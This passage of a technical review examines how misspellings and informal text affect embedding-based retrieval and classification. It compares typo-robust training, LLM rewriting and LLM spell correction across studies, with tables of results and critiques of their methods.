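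On ANTIQUE, E5-Mistral's nDCG@10 stayed at 0.41 for the original queries and at 0.37 to 0.38 for the misspelled ones. CharacterBERT's fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.27 for the original queries and from 0.26 to between 0.23 and 0.25 for the misspelled ones. The vectors of altered queries moved closer to those of the originals, and the scores of individual queries varied less in most cases, but the average quality of the results did not improve.

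The experiment by Hagen and colleagues is a weak test of what full retraining could do for a large model, because they trained only E5-Mistral's instruction, on about half the data, and compressed the model to fit in memory. The 2025 paper QE-RAG, which introduced a benchmark of questions with entry errors, also trained a search model on noisy queries.

Hagen and colleagues warn that typo training may make a model worse at handling other variations. They base this on one comparison, in which CharacterBERT was slightly less robust than SBERT to every change except misspelling. The two models also differ in their networks and the rest of their training, so typo training may not be the cause. A developer can easily check for this side effect by testing the retrained model on keyword queries and rephrased queries as well as misspelled ones.

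### Copying a model's vectors for clean text

Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, worked on social-media text, with its slang, abbreviations and deliberate misspellings. They began with LASER, an older model that gives sentences in many languages comparable vectors. LASER served as the teacher and stayed fixed. The student, RoLASER, received a noisy version x′ of each sentence x and learned to reproduce the teacher's vector for the standard version by minimising the squared distance

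‖ student(x′) − teacher(x) ‖²

The training data were two million English sentences from the web. A program applied random combinations of 12 kinds of noise to them but left about 28% unchanged, so that the student model would also learn standard text.

Nishimwe and colleagues tested the models by adding noise to 1,012 clean sentences and having each model match every noisy sentence to its original. The candidates included many near-copies with a changed name, number or causal relation. The table shows the percentage of wrong matches.

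| Noise | LASER | RoLASER |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters, as in "loV3" | 68.6 | 3.0 |
| Missing or extra spaces | 22.8 | 2.5 |
| Keyboard slips | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Abbreviations (the hardest of three sets) | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| Words that sound alike | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Common misspellings | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Random mixture | 13.2 | 1.2 |

This training reduced the errors by a factor of 23 for lookalike characters but only 2.8 for ordinary keyboard slips, the smallest reduction. This may be because lookalike characters follow a few fixed patterns, while a slipped finger can turn a word into dozens of different strings.

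RoLASER's improvement over LASER was much smaller on real posts. On Reddit sentences, wrong matches fell from 4.1% to 2.3%. On Twitter sentences, they fell from 0.10% to 0.05%. Nishimwe and colleagues count this as twice as good, but with 1,967 sentences it is a drop from two errors to one. In three classification tests on tweets, RoLASER beat LASER by 0.3 to 1.3 points. RoLASER also has more than twice as many parameters and a newer type of network, so the noisy training may not explain all of the improvement.

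A second student model took characters as input instead of subword tokens and did worse than LASER on most kinds of noise. It gave noisy and standard sentences almost identical vectors, but those vectors were too far from the teacher's. Giving both versions similar vectors is not enough, because a model that gave every text the same vector would do that perfectly.

Some nonstandard text is also ambiguous. Nishimwe and colleagues point out that "smh" can mean "shaking my head" or "so much hate". Their method may move its embedding towards the embeddings of both phrases.

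### Access, re-indexing and the rival spell-checker

Retraining requires the model's weights, which customers of a commercial embedding service don't have. It also requires misspellings suited to the language of the text. The programs that generate misspellings for these methods imitate mistakes in English, and Tasawong and colleagues note that languages with other alphabets would need their own programs.

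If the training changes how the model embeds documents, the operator has to embed the whole collection again. Using CharacterBERT only for queries, which contain most of the typing errors, and keeping BERT's vectors for the documents would avoid this. Zhuang and Zuccon tried this combination, training both networks together, and it did significantly worse than using CharacterBERT for both. They suggest that the two networks' vectors are too different to match easily.

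An operator can avoid re-indexing by training the query encoder to fit existing document vectors. *Noise-robust Dense Retrieval Via Contrastive Alignment Post Training* (2023) keeps the document encoder fixed and trains the query encoder to align noisy queries with clean ones. It reports about the same benefit as training on misspelled queries. RoLASER's vectors can also work alongside those of its teacher, LASER. When Nishimwe and colleagues matched noisy English posts to German translations embedded with LASER, using RoLASER for the English reduced the error rate from 5.8% to 4.6%.

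Zhuang and Zuccon also compared their best model, CharacterBERT with self-teaching, with an ordinary BERT-based model given spell-checked queries. With Microsoft's Bing spell-checker, the ordinary model scored 30.3 on misspelled MS MARCO queries, against 26.3 for CharacterBERT. On DL-Typo's real errors the gap was much wider, at 71.6 to 47.3, and the ordinary model scored only slightly higher, 72.2, when people corrected the queries. The spell-checker had almost no negative effect on results for clean queries.

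Microsoft's checker was trained on a very large amount of web text and search behaviour. A simple rule-based checker worked much less well. It raised the ordinary model's score on misspelled MS MARCO queries only to 23.1, and it lowered the score on clean queries from 32.5 to 27.6 by changing words that were already correct. ToRoDer's later score of 59.8 on DL-Typo is closer to the result with Microsoft's checker but still about 12 points lower, though ungraded passages in its results may account for part of the gap.

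## Rewriting text with a language model for classification and similarity tasks

Microsoft's spell-checker repaired the misspelled DL-Typo queries almost as well as people did. Tweets and customer messages also contain slang, abbreviations and unfinished sentences, which an ordinary spell-checker mostly leaves unchanged. Lexical normalization converts nonstandard words to standard ones, such as "tmrw" to "tomorrow". *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) describes it as a long-standing step in preparing noisy text, held back by a lack of hand-labelled examples in most languages. Small models trained for this task do best with a few languages and become less accurate in each one as developers add more. A large language model doesn't need hand-labelled examples and can rewrite the whole text, but it is harder to control.

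### The proposal and its results

Harris, Butani and Hashmy (2024), in *Enhancing Embedding Performance through Large Language Model-based Text Enrichment and Rewriting*, tested this kind of rewriting in four steps:

1. They removed web addresses, hashtags and mentions of other users, and converted the text to lower case.
2. ChatGPT 3.5, with its default settings, rewrote the text according to a prompt.
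3. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turned the rewritten text into a vector.
4. They used the vectors in three MTEB tasks and compared the scores with those of the same embedding model without rewriting.

The prompts combine correction with expansion. ChatGPT is supposed to fix spelling and grammar, write out acronyms, use consistent terms and restructure unclear sentences. It is also supposed to add context, resolve ambiguous words and infer missing information, such as a sentence's subject. Given the tweet "ad out 4 the season smh", it might write that the basketball player Anthony Davis will miss the rest of the season. Changing "4" to "for" is safe, but reading "ad" as Anthony Davis is a guess.

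TwitterSemEval consists of pairs of tweets, and average precision measures how well the embedding model gives pairs with the same meaning higher cosine scores than other pairs. In Banking77, a classifier sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 intents. In Amazon Counterfactual, the classifier predicts whether a sentence from a product review describes something that did not happen, as in "I wish I had bought the larger size". The metric for both classification tasks is accuracy.

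| Text and embedding model | Banking77 | TwitterSemEval | Amazon Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting, text-embedding-3-large | 85.69 | 77.13 | 78.93 |
| Prompt 1, text-embedding-3-large | 82.24 | 84.84 | 68.90 |
| Prompt 2, text-embedding-3-large | 78.73 | 82.95 | 71.90 |
| Prompt 3, text-embedding-3-large | 75.50 | 83.10 | 76.20 |
| Prompt 4, text-embedding-3-large | 79.71 | 85.34 | 68.00 |
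| No rewriting, SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 88.81 | 81.52 | 77.93 |

With the best prompt, rewriting raised text-embedding-3-large's TwitterSemEval score by 8.21 points, putting it above the score of SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which led the MTEB leaderboard at the time. But every prompt lowered the scores on the other two tasks, by at least 3.45 points on Banking77 and 2.73 on Amazon Counterfactual. Using one prompt for all three tasks lowers the average score from 80.6 to between 77.7 and 78.7, depending on the prompt.

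### What the Twitter gain can and cannot show

Harris and colleagues developed their prompts by testing variations of them on TwitterSemEval, the only task where scores improved. The prompt that scores best on a test set will usually score somewhat lower on new data, because part of its lead is luck. Selection is unlikely to explain the entire gain, since even the worst prompt added 5.8 points. But because the prompts were developed on TwitterSemEval, the other two tasks are a better guide to how they will perform on a new kind of text.

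The experiment also doesn't establish that correcting errors caused the gain. The researchers did not count the errors in the tweets, vary their number or test a prompt for correcting errors only. ChatGPT may have helped by fixing misspellings, explaining names or writing every tweet in the same style. Removing the hashtags and capitals could also have contributed, if the baseline scores came from the public leaderboard, where models receive the unaltered text.

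Prompts 3 and 4 are identical as printed in the paper, yet their scores differ by 2.2 points on TwitterSemEval, 4.2 on Banking77 and 8.2 on Amazon Counterfactual. One of them was probably misprinted, because Harris and colleagues describe prompt 4 as having slightly different wording. They also write that prompt 2 beat prompt 1 on Banking77, but in their table it scored 3.5 points lower. The gaps between prompts 3 and 4 reflect either variation between ChatGPT runs or a small change in wording that changed the score by as much as 8.2 points. In both cases, the ranking of the four prompts means little, and a single run is not enough to choose one.

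Prompt 1 has the best of the four scores on Banking77, possibly because it is the only prompt that includes an instruction to return an improved question when the user asks a question. Without that instruction, ChatGPT may sometimes have answered the customer instead of rewriting the message. The paper gives no examples of rewritten messages, so readers cannot check this.

### Why tweet pairs may gain while classification loses

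Rewriting both tweets of a pair gives them a common style, which could help even if neither contained an error. Suppose a tweet's vector is the sum of a meaning part of length 1 and a style part of length 0.6, at right angles to each other. Two tweets with the same meaning and unrelated styles then have a cosine similarity of

1 / (1 + 0.6²) = 0.74

Two tweets in the same style whose meaning parts have a cosine of only 0.7 score higher:

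(0.7 + 0.6²) / (1 + 0.6²) = 0.78

Before rewriting, the pair of tweets with different meanings has a higher similarity score than the pair with the same meaning. If a language model rewrites all four tweets in one style, the score of the pair with the same meaning rises to 1, while the other pair's score stays at 0.78.

In classification, rewriting may remove the details that decide the label. Suppose a bank has one intent for cards that have not arrived and another for questions about delivery times. "Still no card??" belongs to the first, but a polite rewrite such as "Could you tell me about the delivery of my card?" fits the second at least as well. Similarly, rewriting "I wish the strap had been longer" as "The strap is too short" keeps the complaint but removes the counterfactual.

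Harris and colleagues did not test these explanations, but *GenEOL* provides some support for them. Thirukovalluru and Dhingra (2024) also used ChatGPT 3.5 to rewrite texts, and their tests included the same three tasks. They prompted it to change a text's sentence structure, shorten it, write a statement that follows from it, or paraphrase it, all while keeping the core meaning. None of the prompts was aimed at repairing errors. They then embedded the original and eight rewrites with Mistral 7B, a text-generating model without contrastive training, and averaged the nine vectors.

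| Task | Original only | Original and eight rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterSemEval | 73.75 | 76.82 |
| Duplicate questions | 69.18 | 77.58 |
| Banking77 | 82.89 | 82.73 |
| Amazon Counterfactual | 74.91 | 71.59 |
| Emotion classification | 50.70 | 47.54 |

Both pair tasks improved and all three classification tasks got worse, as in the study by Harris and colleagues. Paraphrasing can evidently help with tweet pairs even without a request for corrections, though ChatGPT may have fixed some spelling anyway. Thirukovalluru and Dhingra give a similar explanation for the losses in classification, where a label can depend on something like emotion or intent that the rewrites don't always keep.

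The loss on Banking77 was 0.16 points, compared with at least 3.45 when Harris and colleagues replaced the original text. Including the original text's vector in the average may have preserved the text's details. The embedding models also differ, so a developer would have to test this, for example by comparing the rewritten text's vector alone with the average of the two vectors.

Thirukovalluru and Dhingra also tested rewriting only one sentence of each pair. On seven tests of sentence similarity, the average correlation with people's ratings, multiplied by 100, was 72.9 without rewriting and 79.7 with 16 rewrites of each sentence. With 32 rewrites of one sentence and none of the other, it was between 68.9 and 69.9, below the score without rewriting. They suggest that averaging many rewrites keeps mainly the core of a sentence, while the vector of the unedited sentence still includes incidental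 details, so the two match less well. A company that rewrites incoming questions but compares them with old, unedited ones could make its duplicate detection worse.

The quality of the rewriter also matters. With one short prompt and no examples, ChatGPT's rewrites gave an average of 79.9, and those from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model gave 76.5. The poorer rewrites left out essential details or invented new ones. Generating eight rewrites took 1.6 seconds per example, compared with 0.05 seconds for a plain embedding.

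### Rewriting text to resemble the training examples

A classifier works best on text that resembles its training data, which isn't necessarily standard prose. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) showed a language model several of a classifier's training examples and told it to rewrite each new text as if it were one of them. They then ran the unchanged classifier on the original and the rewrites, and combined its predictions by averaging the probabilities or taking a vote.

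O'Brien and colleagues trained BERT on one dataset for each task, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment, and tested it on datasets from other sources. Rewriting raised accuracy on the unfamiliar texts by an average of 5.12 points for sentiment and 7.18 for toxic comments, and did little harm on familiar ones. Translating the texts into German and back added only 2.85 points on average, and inserting or substituting words lowered accuracy slightly.

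The two methods have different aims, which may explain why one produced these gains and the other produced the losses on Banking77 and Amazon Counterfactual. Harris and colleagues gave ChatGPT general instructions to clarify and enrich the text, with no information about the labels or the training data. O'Brien and colleagues kept the prediction for the original text alongside those for the rewrites, and steered the rewrites towards text the classifier already handled well. They also fine-tuned all of BERT for each task, so their results may not carry over to a simple classifier on top of fixed embeddings.

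Their third task is the closest to cleaning up social-media text. They restyled news articles with known topics as social-media posts, so only the style differed from the familiar test set. Rewriting these posts raised BERT's accuracy by just 1.15 points. The larger gains for sentiment and toxicity came from datasets that also differed in subject and in how people chose the examples, so they don't measure how well rewriting repairs informal language.

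To save money, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote a text only when the classifier was uncertain about it. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities p that the classifier gave to the possible labels:

H = −Σ p log p

With three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the first prediction and send the second text to the language model to rewrite. Selecting texts this way reduced the number of rewrites by 58% on average and kept the gains in accuracy.

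The method assumes that damaged text makes the classifier less confident, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) suggests is not always true. Typing errors in 10% of the words and mixtures of several kinds of noise lowered one classifier's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but a few typos could reverse decisions that a different classifier had made with high confidence. With a confidence threshold chosen so that 95% of accepted decisions would be correct on clean text, every system tested met the target on other clean texts but missed it on noisy ones. O'Brien and colleagues also set their entropy threshold on familiar text. Developers who expect typing errors should set the threshold on a sample that contains them, because otherwise some of the worst mistakes will never reach the rewriter.

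### Correcting clinical notes

Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, tested correction on medical notes, which are much longer than tweets. They added errors to notes on 35,774 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database, by inserting misspellings supplied by Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, and deleting spaces between words. They also used Mixtral to correct staff errors, such as "tioleted" for "toileted" and "tmw" for "tomorrow", in notes on 6,336 residents of Australian aged-care homes.

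The classifiers predicted deaths from the hospital notes, and depression and falls from the aged-care notes. Sarwar and colleagues gave them either word counts weighted by inverse document frequency or embeddings. The embeddings were averages of token vectors from Word2Vec and two medical BERT-type models. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 for guessing).

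Predictions of death changed little when fewer than about 10% of the words contained errors, and got worse above that. The threshold is approximate because the researchers raised the error rate in steps of five percentage points. In their conclusions, they call the decline at higher rates significant, but in their results they describe the overall reduction in ROC-AUC as "not substantial".

Long texts repeat their important words, which probably explains much of this tolerance. According to the preprint by Sarwar and colleagues, the hospital text for each patient averaged 3,956 BERT tokens. The classifiers also trained on notes with errors, so they could learn some of the misspellings.

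Word counts predicted all the outcomes better than embeddings did, even though errors greatly enlarge the vocabulary that a word counter has to handle. With errors in 20% of the words, the number of different words in the hospital notes rose from about 129,000 to 1.2 million, while different BERT tokens rose only from 15,465 to 15,942. However, one version of the word counts used only the 5,000 most frequent words, which would exclude most misspellings. Sarwar and colleagues suggest that particular drugs and symptoms predict death well, and that averaging thousands of token vectors weakens their effect on the embedding. None of their embeddings came from a model trained contrastively to embed whole texts, so the result is weak evidence about current embedding models.

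Staff had made errors in only about 7.5% of the words in the aged-care notes, so there was little performance to recover, and correcting the errors changed ROC-AUC by only 0.002 to 0.004. Sarwar and colleagues left the individual scores out of the journal article because the care homes treat the system as intellectual property, but had charted them in the preprint.

The researchers also compared correctors on hospital notes for 6,750 patients, with errors in 10% of the words. The classifiers made similar predictions whether the notes were corrected by Mixtral, Llama 3.3, a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 or a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The classifiers already tolerated this much noise, so the test could hardly distinguish a good corrector from a mediocre one. Mixtral also generated the misspellings, which may have made them easier for language models to correct than people's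 misspellings. The "clean" notes may contain errors too, since the researchers treated them as error-free only because no earlier study had reported any.

### What the corrector got wrong

Mixtral did not detect misspellings reliably. Sarwar and colleagues checked 136 aged-care notes by hand and found that it identified all the misspelled words and no others in 45% of them, and missed or wrongly flagged a single word in another 17%. It marked medical shorthand such as "obs" and "RN" as misspelled. In one note containing "angry", it reported the misspelling "angly", which was not in the text.

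Mixtral estimated that its corrections lowered the error rate in these notes from 7.5% to 3.4%. It flags correct medical terms as errors and misses real errors, so the actual reduction could be larger or smaller.

The preprint shows how a correction can change the meaning of a nursing note. A nurse had written that staff repositioned a sleeping resident, then "fluids given. nil problems settled ator". "Ator" is apparently short for "at time of report". Mixtral turned this into "No fluid issues were settled or ator." The corrected note no longer records that the resident received fluids, so a classifier that looks for signs of dehydration would do better with the original.

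Although prompted to correct only spelling, Mixtral often changed grammar too. Both Mixtral and GPT-4 had trouble separating the two in the researchers' trials. Giving the model single words instead of sentences did not solve this, because it corrected words less well without context. Since instructions alone are not enough to limit a language model to spelling corrections, a program could compare each correction with the original and reject any that changes a number, a drug name or more than a few letters of a word.

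### How much short texts have to gain

Spelling errors in short user-written texts often lower scores by only a few points, which limits how much correction can recover. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) collected spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages and inserted them into three kinds of test, including intent classification. The average loss for nine language models was between 2.3 and 4.3 points.

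Given these figures, rewriting looks unpromising for a task like Banking77. Suppose typing errors lower the score by 4.3 points on the messages that contain them. Suppose also that rewriting removes all of this harm but lowers the score by 3.45 points on every message, as it did with the best prompt. Rewriting then raises the average score only if more than 80% of the messages contain errors (3.45 / 4.3). This threshold is a rough guide, because the numbers come from different models and datasets. A corrector that leaves clean messages unchanged would be worthwhile even if far fewer messages contained errors.

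Customers also surround their requests with greetings, thanks and remarks on other subjects. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (Bogachov, Letov and Zhao, 2026) added such material to Banking77 and to CLINC150, a set with 150 intents. The researchers trained separate classifiers for clean and noisy messages on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and compared ways of pooling the token vectors. The table shows F1, which combines what share of a label's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it uses the label.

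| Pooling | Banking77, clean | Banking77, noisy | CLINC150, clean | CLINC150, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 88.65 | 86.43 | 83.11 | 83.66 |
| Highest value in each dimension | 89.63 | 88.89 | 88.26 | 88.88 |
| Last token | 90.79 | 89.97 | 89.56 | 88.78 |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 90.74 | 90.31 | 88.81 | 89.25 |

The plain average has the largest loss, 2.2 points. It gives each token in "Hi there, hope you're well" as much weight as each token in the request. Learned weights let the classifier give the greeting less influence, and the loss on Banking77 shrinks to 0.4 points. On CLINC150, three of the four methods scored slightly higher with the noise, but the differences were smaller than the typical variation between training runs. A language model could delete the greetings, but this would hardly improve a classifier already trained on similar messages.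 RoLASER likewise improved tweet classification by only about a point or less over its teacher.

No published study appears to have used a current embedding model to compare clean, noisy and repaired versions of the same short messages. Such a test would have to measure the effects of correction and expansion separately, and apply both to clean messages too. Until someone runs it, developers have to test rewriting themselves on a labelled sample of the messages their application handles.

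### Letting the language model assign the label

A classifier built on embeddings is cheap to run because it doesn't need a large language model to process each text. Rewriting every text with a language model removes much of that saving, and a developer who is already paying for the language model could use it to classify the texts directly.

Typing errors reduce accuracy more for some language models than for others. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on classifying requests to a voice assistant by intent, without training them for the task. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, converting the text to lower case made no difference, and removing punctuation made very little. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as many points from typing errors as its successor,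 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Telling such a model to ignore the noise may not help. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested this on detecting offensive language in Danish social-media posts. An instruction to disregard misspellings, slang and odd punctuation lowered performance in six of eight cases, including by 45.8% in one case with Gemma. The researchers suggest that the models could already handle the noise, and that the extra instruction distracted them from identifying offensive posts.

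## Correcting misspelled queries with a language model before retrieval

Many commercial search engines spell-check each query before searching, as Zhuang and Zuccon point out. Whether correction helps depends on how many errors it fixes and how many correct queries it damages.

### How spell-checkers choose a word

The simplest spell-checkers look up each word in a dictionary. If the word is missing, they replace it with the entry that takes the fewest edits to reach, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one letter. This works badly for names, because dictionaries contain few of them. Given the query "Where was Arve Furset born?", a spell-checker probably wouldn't find "Furset" in its dictionary and could change it to "corset", which is two edits away.

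Statistical spell-checkers also use records of what people type. For a typed word t, they choose the intended word c with the highest value of

P(c) × P(t | c)

Here P(c) is how common c is, and P(t | c) is the chance that someone who means c will type t. The typed word is also a candidate, so the checker can leave it unchanged.

New terms are difficult for this method because the records are always somewhat out of date. Perçin and colleagues note that spell-checkers often flag "agentic", which recently became popular in discussions of AI. Suppose "genetic" makes up one word in 100,000 in a checker's records, and people who mean "genetic" type "agentic" once in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying these gives a product of one in a billion for "genetic". If the checker's estimate for "agentic" is only one in ten billion, it will change "agentic" to "genetic". Once "agentic" makes up one word in ten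 million in the records, its product is almost a hundred times that of "genetic", and the checker will leave it alone.

A search engine with many users can update these estimates constantly. This may be one reason Microsoft's checker did much better than a simple rule-based one in Zhuang and Zuccon's tests.

### What language models add

A language model can use the rest of the query to interpret each word. It can change "decease" to "disease" in "heart decease symptoms", even though "decease" is also a word. It can also correct grammar, and it doesn't need a prepared list of errors.

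*Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) tested GPT-4 on two standard sets of sentences with errors, many written by people learning English. On JFLEG, which has four human corrections for each sentence, GPT-4 scored 64.9, just above the previous best of 64.7. On BEA-19 it scored 59.6, while the best systems trained for the task scored 75.9. BEA-19 scoring counts only edits that exactly match the human ones as correct, so a good correction that uses different words lowers the score.

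Singh and colleagues therefore asked three annotators to choose between GPT-4's corrections and the human ones for 100 sentences from each set. The annotators preferred GPT-4's corrections 73% of the time on JFLEG and 68% on BEA-19.

People who compare two corrections may favour the one that reads better, but a corrected search query must still find what the user was looking for. One BEA-19 sentence lists things that people throw away around a city, including "frigo" and "amianto". GPT-4 translated these into "fridge" and "asbestos", although the prompt told it to be conservative and keep the original words as far as possible. The sentence is better English, but the same change to a search for Italian pages about "amianto" would remove the one word that finds them.

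### Overcorrection

Overcorrection means changing text that was already right, often by replacing a rare word with a common one. Language models are prone to it because they learn to produce likely text, and rare names are unlikely. They also write the whole query again, so they can change any part of it, whereas a dictionary checker leaves the words it recognizes alone.

Garg, Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries*, measured how often this happens at Amazon. They compared three correctors on 1,618 queries, of which 28.7% were already correct. The first, SymSpell, is a fast dictionary method, which they applied to queries and catalogue entries written in Latin letters. They gave the second, a small commercial language model called Claude Haiku, a prompt with information about the catalogue but did not train it for the task. They trained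 the third, a six-layer network, on millions of misspelled titles and real corrections from search records.

| Corrector | Output exactly right | Correct queries left unchanged | Misspelled queries changed | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymSpell | 22.2% | 65.1% | 84.2% | under 1 ms |
| Claude Haiku | 48.3% | 53.5% | 98.8% | about 800 ms |
| Small trained network | 41.1% | 88.4% | 72.0% | under 4 ms |

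Claude Haiku produced the most exact matches but changed nearly half of the correct queries. It tended to expand short queries into guesses at the user's meaning, such as "Mr.Children", a Japanese rock band. Garg and colleagues consider such guesses reasonable in meaning, and some might retrieve the right music, so exact matching may understate their usefulness.

Haiku's lead in exact matches depends on the unusually high share of misspelled queries in the test. The figures imply that Haiku fixed about 46% of the misspelled queries and the small network about 22%. At those rates, Haiku would produce more correct queries overall than the network only if about 60% or more of queries were misspelled. Most estimates of the share of misspelled queries in real searches are below 30%.

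### Correction in question-answering systems

*QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested correction in systems that search Wikipedia and then write an answer. It used six question sets, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. A program added errors to 0%, 20% or 40% of the questions by substituting letters from neighbouring keys, similar-looking letters or common misspellings. Each word in an affected question had a 30% chance of being selected for an error, so a nine-word question could easily have two or three misspelled words.

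The embedding model BGE retrieved three passages for each question, and either Llama3 (eight billion parameters) or Qwen2 (seven billion) wrote the answer. The score is token-level F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and a reference answer. For example, the answer "Paris France" scores 67 out of 100 when the reference is "Paris", because it contains the whole reference but only half of its words are correct.

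Averaged over both language models and all six sets, F1 fell from 41.84 on clean questions to 38.04 when 20% of the questions were damaged and 34.39 when 40% were. Dividing each loss by the share of damaged questions gives about 19 points per damaged question in both cases, nearly half of the clean score.

Asking the language model to correct the question before the search made the results much worse. With Llama3 and 40% of the questions damaged, F1 fell from 29.92 to 22.26 on HotpotQA and from 52.27 to 36.30 on TriviaQA. The table gives Llama3's average over the six sets, calculated from the published scores.

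| Method | No damaged questions | 20% damaged | 40% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 39.32 | 35.70 | 32.22 |
| Llama3 corrects the question | 28.65 | 26.96 | 27.04 |
| Noise-trained search model | 39.71 | 36.65 | 33.69 |
| Noise-trained search model and trained corrector | 39.70 | 37.70 | 35.25 |

The table leaves out Qwen2 because several of its published scores for 40% damage appear to be in the wrong rows. Its scores at the other two damage levels show the same harm from direct correction.

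Direct correction lowered scores by more than ten points even when every question was clean, so the correction step must have caused the loss. On TriviaQA, direct correction scored slightly higher with 40% of the questions damaged (36.30) than with none damaged (33.99). Retrieving more passages, up to 15 per question, recovered little of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to overcorrection, but replacing a few rare words doesn't seem to fully explain why the score on clean TriviaQA questions fell from 63.32 to 33.99. Llama3 may also have answered some questions instead of correcting them, or added remarks that became part of the search query. Current language models probably follow an instruction to correct queries better than these two small models from 2024, but Claude Haiku's results on Japanese queries show that the problem persists.

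Asking the models to consider whether the question contained errors as they answered, without asking them to rewrite it, made almost no difference. At 20% damage, the average F1 was 37.94 with this prompt and 38.04 without it.

### Correction with the help of retrieved passages

Zhang and colleagues then trained a language model to correct questions using search results. The system first searches with the misspelled question, then gives the model that question and the passages it found. The model writes a corrected question, and the system searches again with it. If someone misspells the name of a minor footballer, the passages may contain the correct spelling, so the model can correct the name without having learned it in training.

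Passages can also lead the model to answer the question instead of correcting it. The researchers therefore trained it on 1,000 HotpotQA examples to take a question with its passages and output the correct question. They also trained BGE on HotpotQA questions, 20% of them damaged, using a contrastive loss like those used to train typo-tolerant encoders.

With both changes, average F1 for the two language models rose from 34.39 to 37.52 at 40% damage and from 38.04 to 40.16 at 20%. The unrepaired system scored 41.84 on clean questions, so the changes recovered about 42% and 56% of the lost F1, respectively. The repaired system scored 42.33 on clean questions, so the trained corrector did not cause the harm that direct correction did.

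These figures combine the effects of the corrector and the new search model. With Llama3, the two contributed about equally. At 40% damage, the search model alone recovered 21% of the loss, and adding the corrector raised this to 43%. At 20% damage, adding the corrector raised the recovery from 26% to 55%.

The same program added errors to the training and test questions, so the gains could be smaller on real errors. The scores also measure the answers, not the search results. In a preliminary test, giving the language model the correct question improved its answers even when the passages had been retrieved using the question with errors. Some of the corrector's benefit may therefore come from giving the model a clearer question rather than better passages.

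### Matching altered claims to fact-checks

Correction by a language model worked very well in a different kind of search, where fact-checkers look for existing fact-checks of claims that are spreading online. People often change these claims as they pass them on. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to alter tweets in ways that fact-checkers see in practice, such as adding typos and slang, replacing names or rewriting the claim in a dialect. A second GPT-4o step filtered out versions that no longer matched the original fact-check.

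The table shows how much typos changed the score for finding the right fact-check, measured as mean average precision over the first 20 results on a 100-point scale. "Light" and "heavy" refer to the versions with the fewest and most changed characters. One collection contains short statements of checked claims, and the other contains full articles.

| Model | Statements, light | Statements, heavy | Articles, light | Articles, heavy |
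|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −15.2 | −15.0 | −9.2 | −11.9 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | −8.2 | −13.6 | −13.6 | −17.6 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | −8.3 | −8.4 | −9.2 | −11.2 |
| instructor-large | −1.1 | −1.7 | −4.6 | −5.7 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −0.7 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −4.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −3.0 |

The last two models are built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, and typos barely affected their searches of short statements. The small BERT-type models lost 8 to 18 points.

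Magomere and colleagues first tried to improve the results after the search, by having a stronger model re-rank the top 50. In the collection of statements, this raised all-mpnet-base-v2's scores on misspelled claims by more than 20 points. It also raised the scores on the original claims, so a gap of 5 to 6 points remained. A re-ranker also can't recover a fact-check that the first search left out of the top 50. For NV-Embed-v2, re-ranking the short statements made the results worse.

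They then compared training all-mpnet-base-v2 against claim normalization, in which GPT-4o rewrites each claim in a standard form before the search. One kind of training taught the model to give an altered claim the same vector as the original, much as RoLASER learned from LASER. Another used pairs of claims and their fact-checks. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for the collection of short statements.

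| Embedding model | Original claims | Claims with typos | Original, normalized | With typos, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Trained on altered claims | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Trained on fact-check pairs | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Trained on both | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| NV-Embed-v2, untrained | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

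Normalization removed the whole loss from typos for every version of the small model tested. Training the model on the task raised scores on claims with typos by 0.05 to 0.10, but in most cases it raised scores on the original claims more, so the gap did not close. The small model performed best with both training and normalization.

GPT-4o both added the typos and removed them, which probably made them easier to remove than human errors. The researchers also tested 721 claims from outside the training data, supplied by Meedan, a non-profit that supports fact-checkers, and added no errors to them. Normalization raised the small model's score from 52.5 to 58.0 on a 100-point scale, and combining it with training on fact-check pairs gave 62.1. The claims averaged 150 words, so GPT-4o may have helped mainly by cutting irrelevant material rather than by correcting spelling.

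NV-Embed-v2 scored 64.0 on the same claims without repair, higher than every version of the small model, and 64.6 with normalization. A fact-checking organization that can accommodate the larger model's storage needs and slower processing gains more from switching models than from correcting the claims.

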